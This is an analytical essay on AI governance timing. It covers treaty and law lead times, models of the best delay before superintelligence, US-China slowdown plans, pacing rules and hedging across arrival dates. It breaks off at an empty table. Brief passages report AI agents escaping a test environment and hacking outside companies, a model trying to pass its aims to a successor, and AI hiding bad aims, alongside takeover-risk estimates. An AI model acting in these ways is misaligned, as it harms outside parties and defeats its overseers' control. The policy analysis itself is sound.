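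Other governments can lay the foundations for agreements before the United States and China are willing to join, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest. A group of countries took a similar approach with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They negotiated it outside the UN convention and brought it into force less than two and a half years after they began, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still protects people without those three countries, but a treaty on advanced AI would do much less without the countries that build the technology.

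One reason to support AI safety research in China well before any negotiation is that Chinese scientists who already work on safety could help their government decide what an inspection should look for. Western funders could damage this work by presenting safety as something Americans want to impose.

Future politicians also need time to gain influence over AI law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat on San Francisco's city legislature in 2010 and one in the state senate in 2016, so he took 15 years to get from local office to a frontier AI law. But Alex Bores, a computer scientist who sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the New York State Assembly in January 2023, and the legislature passed the bill less than two and a half years later. Someone who already understands AI can thus help pass a law as a junior member, if their legislature has power over AI companies.

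### Should governance strategy depend on the timeline?

In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Siméon Campos (simeon_c) argued that governance strategy should depend on when AGI is expected, and compared the world before and after 2030. If AGI arrived before 2030, Campos gave an 85% chance that one of the organisations already trying to build it would succeed, and a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. After 2030, Campos gave a 90% chance that more companies would be in the race and an 80% chance that some governments would have joined them.

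If advanced AI were to arrive before 2030, Campos would focus on the few companies that mattered, including their senior researchers, and would be wary of plans that needed many parties to agree. For a later arrival, Campos preferred recruiting students, building a safety community in China and working with governments. Campos also thought early arrival justified riskier strategies, because people would have less time to look for safe ones.

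Four years later, the forecast about governments has held up fairly well. Campos counted a policy as strong only if it was comparable to forcing companies to isolate their best models from outside networks during training, and the frontier laws in California and New York require nothing like that. But one recommendation is out of date. Campos advised against publicising the dangers of AGI while governments knew little about the subject, because governments that learned how powerful it was might join the race. The Canadian workshop shows that governments now know more.

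One reader objected that companies rarely accept costly safeguards just because campaigners ask. The reader argued that companies accept them when a state requires it, so work on companies can't be separated from work on governments. SB 53 supports this view because it lets a state hold companies to their own plans. Campos found the point persuasive for smaller companies, which have less money to spend on safety.

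A second objection was that people should not plan around a single date. Moving the median of a broad forecast by two years may change the chance that AGI arrives by a given year by only a few percentage points. A risky strategy might look excellent to someone sure AGI will arrive in 2028, but do lasting damage if it arrives in 2040. For example, campaigners who exaggerated a threat to get a law passed quickly could lose the trust they would need to get a better law passed later.

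Campos agreed that the movement as a whole, and large funders in particular, should hedge, and he wanted them to pay for safety work in China even though he expected AGI fairly soon. Forethought's essay on broad timelines likewise argues that uncertainty matters even more for a community's combined work than for one person's choices. A researcher can reasonably specialise in emergency plans for 2028 because other people can train regulators, but a national government has to do both.

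### Will today's rules suit 2040?

The EU's AI Act shows how quickly new technology can leave gaps in a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, as ChatGPT made such models famous. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have covered job-screening software but had no specific rules for the models that now cause the most concern. The slow process produced a better law in this case, but only because general-purpose models became prominent before the negotiations ended.

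California's law could go out of date in a similar way. Its strictest duties apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power and earn over $500 million a year. By 2040, a small company might train a dangerous model with much less computing power, or a foreign government might train one beyond California's reach. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. This is sensible, but legislators still have to act on the advice.

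Rules can last longer if they describe the harm instead of the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals that people intend to use as weapons, including ones that nobody had invented when countries signed it. SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But companies find it harder to tell whether such a rule applies to them. A computing threshold is easier to check, so legislators may do best to define the danger broadly and let a regulator set the threshold, since the regulator can change it quickly.

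### How much time can a crisis save?

After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, countries agreed on a treaty that required them to notify one another of such accidents. It came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Negotiators could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued the year before. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations did not come into force until October 1996.

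An AI disaster could have the same uneven effect. Governments might agree within months to report dangerous incidents, but rules on how to build AI might take another decade. A crisis also can't create trained people. A week before introducing its Coronavirus Bill, the UK government stopped testing most people with mild symptoms, partly because it lacked the capacity.

Waiting for a crisis would be reckless, since the first serious one might be a catastrophe. Frightened officials who had never thought about the subject could also choose badly. And the crisis might be a rival's success rather than an accident. If the United States believed that China was months away from a decisive lead in AI, Congress could suspend safety rules as fast as it might pass them after a disaster.

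## Should safety work try to delay advanced AI?

Safety work should include preparing for a delay of a year or two that begins when AI is close to automating AI research. Even that could reduce the risk substantially if developers used the time for safety work. A delay of more than about a year would probably need China's cooperation. The case for waiting decades depends heavily on how much we value people not yet born.

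### How a delay changes the problem

If governments or companies can slow AI down, safeguards that take longer to prepare are more likely to be ready in time. On forecaster A's timeline from the earlier examples, a law that takes 6.6 years has about a 60% chance of being ready before advanced AI arrives. Delaying every possible arrival date by one year would raise that chance to 66%, and a five-year delay would raise it to 90%.

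A slowdown also takes time to arrange. If governments need six years to negotiate one, they can't postpone AI that arrives in 2028. Anyone who wants the option of a delay therefore has to prepare it before they know whether they will need it.

### Which arrival date has the lowest total risk?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asked when superintelligence should arrive to minimise the total risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. Each year of delay gives researchers longer to make the transition to it safer, but also adds a year of exposure to other dangers, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented.

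Let *a*ₜ be the risk from superintelligence if it arrives after *t* years of delay, and *b* the yearly risk from everything else. Then:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − *b*)ᵗ × (1 − *a*ₜ)

Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as AI risk falls by more than the other dangers add:

*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₊₁ > *b*

This rule slightly understates the case for waiting, because some of the other disasters would strike worlds that AI would have destroyed anyway. To be exact, we should multiply *b* by the chance of surviving AI's arrival.

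McAleese guessed that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk if it arrived immediately, and that each year of safety research would lower this by one percentage point. For other dangers, he used Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003% a year. New technologies, especially engineered pandemics, add about 8% a century, or 0.09% a year if we spread the risk evenly. On these estimates, a year of delay lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point and adds less than a tenth of a point from other dangers.

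| Delay | Risk from AI on arrival | Risk from everything else while waiting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 years | 40% | 0.9% | 40.5% |
| 20 years | 30% | 1.8% | 31.3% |
| 50 years | 0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The case for delay depends heavily on the guess that safety research removes one point of risk a year. McAleese hoped only that this guess was right to within a factor of ten. If the true figure were 0.1 points a year, the benefit of waiting would barely exceed the harm.

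Progress would probably also slow as researchers solved the easier problems. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, but after 20 years it is 6%, and another year removes only 0.6 percentage points. The best delay is about 39 years if other dangers pose a risk of 0.09% a year, and about 17 years if they pose a risk of 1% a year.

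The other dangers might grow during a delay because people could still use today's AI, or something stronger, to make weapons. But the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI only a 1% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, or about 0.04% a year. McAleese also suggests slowing other dangerous technologies at the same time, though that would need even more cooperation than slowing AI.

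### The best date for people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a very different answer by counting only the interests of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die of ageing and disease if they wait long enough, a danger that McAleese's model leaves out. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

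(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is that high because the assumed gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk if superintelligence arrives now, *m*₀ is the yearly chance of death today (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly chance of death after superintelligence arrives (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to nine cases.

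| Risk if it arrived now | Risk falls by 2% of its level a year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

A short delay is enough if safety improves very quickly. If it improves very slowly, many people would die before the delay made AI much safer, so a long delay makes sense only if the initial risk is very high.

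With a 50% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 9.4 years, while minimising the risk to humanity gives about 39 years. The gap arises almost entirely because a year's delay exposes each living person to a 2.5% chance of death but adds only 0.09% to the chance that humanity ends. The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the same case, someone with ten years left should want a delay of about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want almost 13 years.

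The main objection is that the calculation gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his earlier argument that very long delays could be best if future people count. One critic, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex view, and that working out what that part implies is worthwhile. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

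Bostrom's practical advice is more limited. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then deploying it slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years before wider use.

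The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may accept more risk than humanity should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might then lead a company to launch sooner, which would cancel part of the benefit.

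### A slowdown agreed by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a "Plan A" in which the two governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, outlines the main steps. Countries declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule that companies must publish their algorithms. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained that publication would make unsafe practices easier to spot and let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controlled the best AI. Development would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI could outperform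 top human experts, until researchers had good reason to think the next step was safe.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, and he cites a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. He also thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If we treat that as a 50% risk of catastrophe, a campaign that raised the plan's chance of adoption by ten percentage points would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points. That would be a very large effect for one campaign, though every number here is a guess.

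The plan's timetable already looks late. In the scenario, an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue the deal. At the time of his July interview, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, he, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A reader of the announcement also objected that a government that believed superintelligence was close might simply take over the AI companies.

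Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications in the meantime.

### Slowing American companies first

A domestic slowdown requires action by only one government. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four options. It suggests introducing them mostly in order, but using only one of the second and third.

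| Option | Rule | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Almost no preparation | Companies could store up data and improvements for later |
| Computing shares | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Auditors inside the companies | Most of the extra time comes before AI is most dangerous |
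| Older models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors who can recognise AI research | Some uses are hard to classify |
| Risk limit | Each company stays below a set risk of catastrophe | Trusted independent assessors | Companies may pressure the assessors, and officials may abuse their power |

The project considers a well-run risk limit the best option because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its aims to its successor would have a reason to stop using that model.

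The project's example limit is an average AI takeover risk of about 1% a month for each company. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of takeover. The project admits that this is enormously high compared with the standards for aircraft, but in the same example it estimates a 75% risk from unrestricted development.

Everyone on the team wants aggressive limits once AI can fully automate programming, and wants to try milder ones now. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would have been worthwhile as early as August.

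### Limits proposed by companies and Congress

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) saw this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair until companies agree on specific numbers and on the consequences for exceeding them.

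They also need a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and calculating them takes little computation.

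Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because Bengio and colleagues regard training AI to seek rewards as one of the main ways it acquires dangerous aims. A mixture of secret tests would be harder to game, but companies would have to trust whoever ran them.

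On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while the AI Futures Project's third option would require a wait almost 20 times as long.

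The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its effect would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted the precursor traits, which they could read broadly enough to cover existing products or narrowly enough to miss a dangerous new design. The bill has not passed, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

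### What if rivals don't stop?

Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, yet keep racing because slowing down alone would give a competitor the lead (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Companies can still pause briefly on their own, as OpenAI did with its training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. But by September, executives and researchers were asking governments and other outsiders to restrain the whole field (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

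An American law would solve this problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The second figure is larger because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, so slowing the United States would slow them too. American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined government. If they used a slowdown to improve it, they could end up with a larger lead than if they raced and had their best models stolen.

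This is a good reply for a delay of up to a year. If China depended less on American research than the project thinks, the safe delay might be only a few months. The United States would need reliable information about Chinese progress and would have to be willing to speed up again.

### Stored-up computing power

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have almost 100 times as much after a five-year pause. Progress after the pause might be far faster and harder to control than it would have been without one. McAleese adds that cheap computing would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team.

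Plan A tries to make the build-up of data centres reversible. If the deal collapsed, countries would destroy those built since it began. Kokotajlo wants to return everyone to roughly where they started, so that nobody gains by breaking the agreement. This is logical, but governments would have to promise credibly to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. Improved algorithms would also survive, because governments cannot destroy ideas that companies have published.

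The problem is much smaller for a one-year delay, because at the same growth rate computing power would be 2.5 times as great at the end as at the start. Governments could also limit chip production during a longer pause.

### Can anyone check?

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power suitable for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He expects monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion initially and to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. He thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

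That last claim would weaken as algorithms improved and a dangerous model needed fewer chips. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Inspectors who looked only for very large training runs might therefore miss important progress.

Checking American companies is easier than verifying an international agreement, because auditors with an employee's access could see how each company used its computers. An international agreement needs monitoring equipment that a hostile government can't secretly alter, and the AI Futures Project wants developers to start building it now. Without it, two countries that wanted to stop at once might have to switch off most of their AI chips. Even perfect equipment would only detect violations, and leaders would still have to act on them.

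### Would an agreement break antitrust law?

Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

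The objection applies most strongly to voluntary limits like Altman and Brockman's. A company that slows down because a law requires it has not made a deal with its competitors, so legislation would avoid most of the problem. Until Congress acts, a company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November.

### What would people lose by waiting?

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay would mean that many people die who could have been saved.

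People would still get some of AI's benefits during a slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved beyond its level in July 2026, its effects over the next 20 years would be as large as the internet's. Under Plan A, AI as good as top experts would be available for medical research well before 2040, and the economy would roughly double every year. People would therefore miss out on only what superintelligence could achieve beyond that AI. This reply is weaker for the bill, which would pause advanced development without first allowing AI to reach the expert level.

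A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that each time the end approached, those in charge might find a reason to wait a little longer, and worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. The controls could also help a government become more authoritarian. An expiry date would reduce both dangers, but developers would then know exactly when they could start racing again.

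### Would people use the time well?

A delay reduces AI risk only if people do something useful with it. In the AI Futures Project's example, limits that slow the United States by no more than its lead over China cut the risk of takeover from 75% to about 40%. McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year is far lower, partly because he was thinking about ordinary human research in 2022. The project considers a period when AI can do much of the safety research, so extra months would be worth much more if people could trust the AI's work.

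Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, because AI could hide bad aims and developers might have to restart several training runs as they discovered mistakes. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if only humans did the research. If huge numbers of trustworthy AIs did it, the research might take a few years.

Companies could also waste a delay on paperwork or use it to secretly prepare their next models. The rule reserving 25% of computing power for safety is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research. A company that disguised ordinary AI development as safety research would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. But the publication requirement might discourage researchers from testing safety methods on their company's most advanced designs, because the company would want to keep those designs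 secret.

Bostrom warns that if AI development is paused too early and people decide the pause was pointless, they might refuse to pause later, when it would matter more. The AI Futures Project warns that waiting is also risky, because officials might change their minds, or still be arguing about whether AI had reached the threshold for acting after it had passed a more dangerous one. As a compromise, it proposes starting now with a small requirement, such as devoting 5% of computing power to published safety research, and raising it once auditors have learned how to enforce it.

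## How should one plan without knowing the arrival date?

People who don't know when advanced AI will arrive should prepare for several dates at once, and give early dates more effort than their probability alone would justify. They should also agree in advance what evidence would make them shift effort from one date to another. Some such evidence appeared in November 2026. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, that evidence came early enough for companies to tighten their security, but far too late for governments to start on a treaty.

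### Why keep a broad timeline?

In a March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord begins his argument with the disagreement among experts. Anyone who is confident about a narrow range of years must believe that equally well-informed people who expect other years are almost certainly wrong. Ord finds this hard to justify, because those people come from different fields and know things that no single person can judge.

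Most individual experts are also unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable to combine the three. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. Counting from March 2026, that means a 10% chance that it arrives before about March 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126.

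Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date is convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which they probably won't do until AI is already transforming the world and only hurried, blunt responses are left.

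Ord therefore wants the people who work on AI risk to hold a portfolio, with some preparing for each plausible date. He suspects that specialists, unlike governments, already focus too much on early arrival, so he gives examples of what slow work can achieve. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these successes in hindsight, and many new organisations never grow, so the examples are better evidence of how much slow work can achieve than of how often it succeeds.

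### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad, but thought most people in the field should still focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, or by roughly September 2028, and 50% within five. He thought accounting for other experts' opinions would make his distribution only slightly wider and later, since some of those experts expect very early dates.

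He also thought that work on early scenarios has more leverage, partly because few people are doing it yet. If AI arrives soon, the companies and models involved will also resemble today's, so people can design measures to fit them. Events that are close are easier to think about practically. Finally, he expected early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove, though this reason depends on whether a few years of work could remove much of it.

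Under the lead-time rule, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast but only 50% on Greenblatt's. If work for an early arrival has triple leverage, those figures fall to 57% and 25%. Ord should then choose the five-year project if it is at least 1.75 times as good as the best quick one, while Greenblatt should want it to be at least four times as good. This somewhat exaggerates their disagreement, because Greenblatt's forecast is for the automation of AI research, which would probably happen before AI became transformative in Ord's sense.

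### Does work for an early arrival help later?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer fairly well if AI comes late, and better than work aimed at late arrival would transfer if AI comes early. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, in planning generally, preparing for the harder scenario often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones.

Security work done in case AI arrives early is still useful if it arrives late. A company that learns to protect its models in 2027 will need to replace some of the equipment by 2040, but it will have experienced staff and a habit of taking theft seriously. Longer projects can lose more from a wrong guess about the date. A treaty that is only half negotiated when AI arrives may be of almost no use, though someone who starts a training course with 2040 in mind could be doing useful work by 2029.

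Other early work goes out of date. The United States will hold two presidential elections before 2035, so an adviser who spends 2027 winning the trust of one administration might have to start again with the next. Different companies may also be leading by 2035. Ord points out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before his essay. He suggests that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to policies that could not pass today, because voters might change their minds if, for example, unemployment is high.

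Some early work could make a late arrival more dangerous. Ord expects some people to treat the warnings in *AI 2027* as discredited once the year passes without the events they describe. People tend to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If officials then ignored the next warning, a campaign that had raised the alarm in 2027 would have left the world less prepared for an arrival in 2035. Campaigners can lower this risk by giving a range. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A range is harder to remember than a single year, but it would remain credible if nothing happened in 2027.

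Greenblatt's claim therefore seems right for technical tools and skills but doubtful for publicity and political alliances. Even for tools and skills, it isn't enough to decide how to divide effort, because work for an early arrival might still be useful in 2045 but much less useful than what the same people could have built by then.

### How much extra weight should early arrival get?

Hedging means giving a scenario more effort than its probability alone would justify. In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give arguments for hedging against early arrival and against hedging too much.

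The case for preparing early is that preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvised rules. If governments prepared in the 2020s and it didn't arrive until 2050, they would have paid for testing laboratories and skilled staff earlier than necessary, but they could use both in the meantime.

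The case against precaution is that some measures do harm. Large companies can afford to comply with a badly designed rule more easily than start-ups can, and restrictions on openly shared models could concentrate power in a few companies. Rules might also block defensive uses of today's AI or discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the argument that too little precaution is worse than too much can justify almost any spending, since people can defend every extra safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

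Planners can compare safety measures by estimating how much each one lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million, and one lowers that probability by 0.1 percentage points while the other lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. Both address the same catastrophe, so its severity is no reason to prefer either one. The first programme is 100 times better value, and a funder who approved both because "the stakes are enormous" would have wasted most of the second $100 million. These estimates will often be rough, but planners have reason to be suspicious of a proposal that doesn't include one.

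### Three portfolios and three ways to choose

The example below uses invented scores and the three dates from Taylor and MacAskill's note. Each score is the percentage of avoidable risk that a portfolio removes if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of the given year. Urgent work means testing, monitoring, security and emergency plans. Slow work means training people, building institutions, negotiating treaties and developing theory. Regret is how far a portfolio's score falls below the best score for the same date.

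| Portfolio | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Half and half | 25 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| Slow work | 5 | 50 | 80 | 5 | 35 |

The scores already incorporate Greenblatt's claim about transfer. If advanced AI arrives in 2045, urgent work achieves 38% as much as slow work, while if it arrives in 2027, slow work achieves only 13% as much as urgent work.

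The same table can support any of the three portfolios, depending on the decision rule. Choosing by expected value means multiplying a portfolio's score for each date by the probability of that date and adding the results. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and 2035 and 2045 a 40% chance each, gets 36 for urgent work, 49 for half and half and 53 for slow work, and so would choose slow work. Choosing by worst case means picking the portfolio with the highest minimum score, which is urgent work. Choosing by least regret means picking the portfolio with the smallest maximum regret, which is half and half.

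The option with the highest expected value depends on the forecast. If 2035 and 2045 remain equally likely, slow work is best when the chance of arrival in 2027 is below 33%, an even split is best between 33% and 57%, and urgent work is best above 57%. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, would therefore split the effort, while someone who puts it at 60% would choose urgent work.

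The worst-case rule doesn't account for probability, so it would select urgent work even if the chance of arrival in 2027 were one in a million. A small change in the lowest scores can also change the result. If missed predictions damaged the field's credibility enough to lower urgent work's 2045 score from 30 to 20, the rule would select half and half.

A stranger weakness of the least-regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose someone proposes an all-out emergency campaign that scores 100 if AI arrives in 2027 and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But the other portfolios' regrets for 2027 are now measured against a score of 100, which raises their largest regrets to 60 for urgent work, 75 for half and half and 95 for slow work, so the rule switches to urgent work.

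Expected value is the best starting point because it gives a 50% chance more weight than a 1% chance. The least-regret rule is a useful check when a group can't agree on the probabilities, since it shows which choice nobody will find disastrous afterwards. The worst-case rule suits narrower decisions where the precaution is cheap and failure would be terrible, such as whether a power station needs a way to run without its computers.

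The scores in the table are also for groups that never change course. A group could begin with half and half, then move its people to slow work if 2027 passed without AI taking over AI research. If this raised its 2045 score from 60 to 75, its expected value under the first forecast would rise from 49 to 55, which is higher than the value for slow work. A group that began with slow work would gain less from being able to switch, because it might have only months to build monitoring systems after it saw the danger.

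### Measures that work on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for talking to other countries. These would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if developers moved to an entirely new kind of AI. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if advanced AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it is further off.

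A measure has to produce something quickly to belong on this list. A government testing team qualifies if it hires ten experienced people who can examine a model within months, then trains others over the following years. A new research institute that will publish nothing until 2030 doesn't qualify, however valuable it may be later. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposals might not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

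Campaigners can demand a pause without knowing exactly how capable AI has become, and some say this makes their demand work on any timeline. But the effect of a pause depends on when it happens. Bostrom warns that a pause long before AI becomes dangerous could use up public patience.

A portfolio also needs measures that suit only one arrival date. Emergency powers for 2027 may be obsolete by 2045, and a treaty begun now can't help in 2027, but each could be the most valuable measure in its own scenario. Robust measures, which help whatever the date, are a good place to start for a government that has done little, but they matter less to a specialist whose community already has them.

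### What should count as a trigger?

A trigger is an observation that planners decide in advance will lead them to shift effort. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan based on late arrival once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Choosing the trigger beforehand makes it harder to explain the evidence away when it comes.

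Triggers can also stop people from changing plans too often by letting them ignore most of the news. Someone who instead reconsiders after every new model may abandon a project that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for a faster one and end up with something worse.

Different responses should be triggered by different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can begin when wages fall and jobs are lost. But governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to build these programs before they know when they will use them.

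Sarma and colleagues are nevertheless wary of automatic triggers. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers had designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are also hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them. They therefore favour using such indicators for continuous assessment. But hardly anyone had tied those milestones to a particular response, so their limited effect on policy is weak evidence against triggers that have a response attached.

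### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has a trigger of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangers from its models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before.

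Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. A doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to speed progress up further if it continues. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it may act on a forecast.

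The dispute over whether Anthropic has met this threshold lasted most of 2026. In May, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion in an earlier report on risks from automated research, and positions changed quickly after that.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
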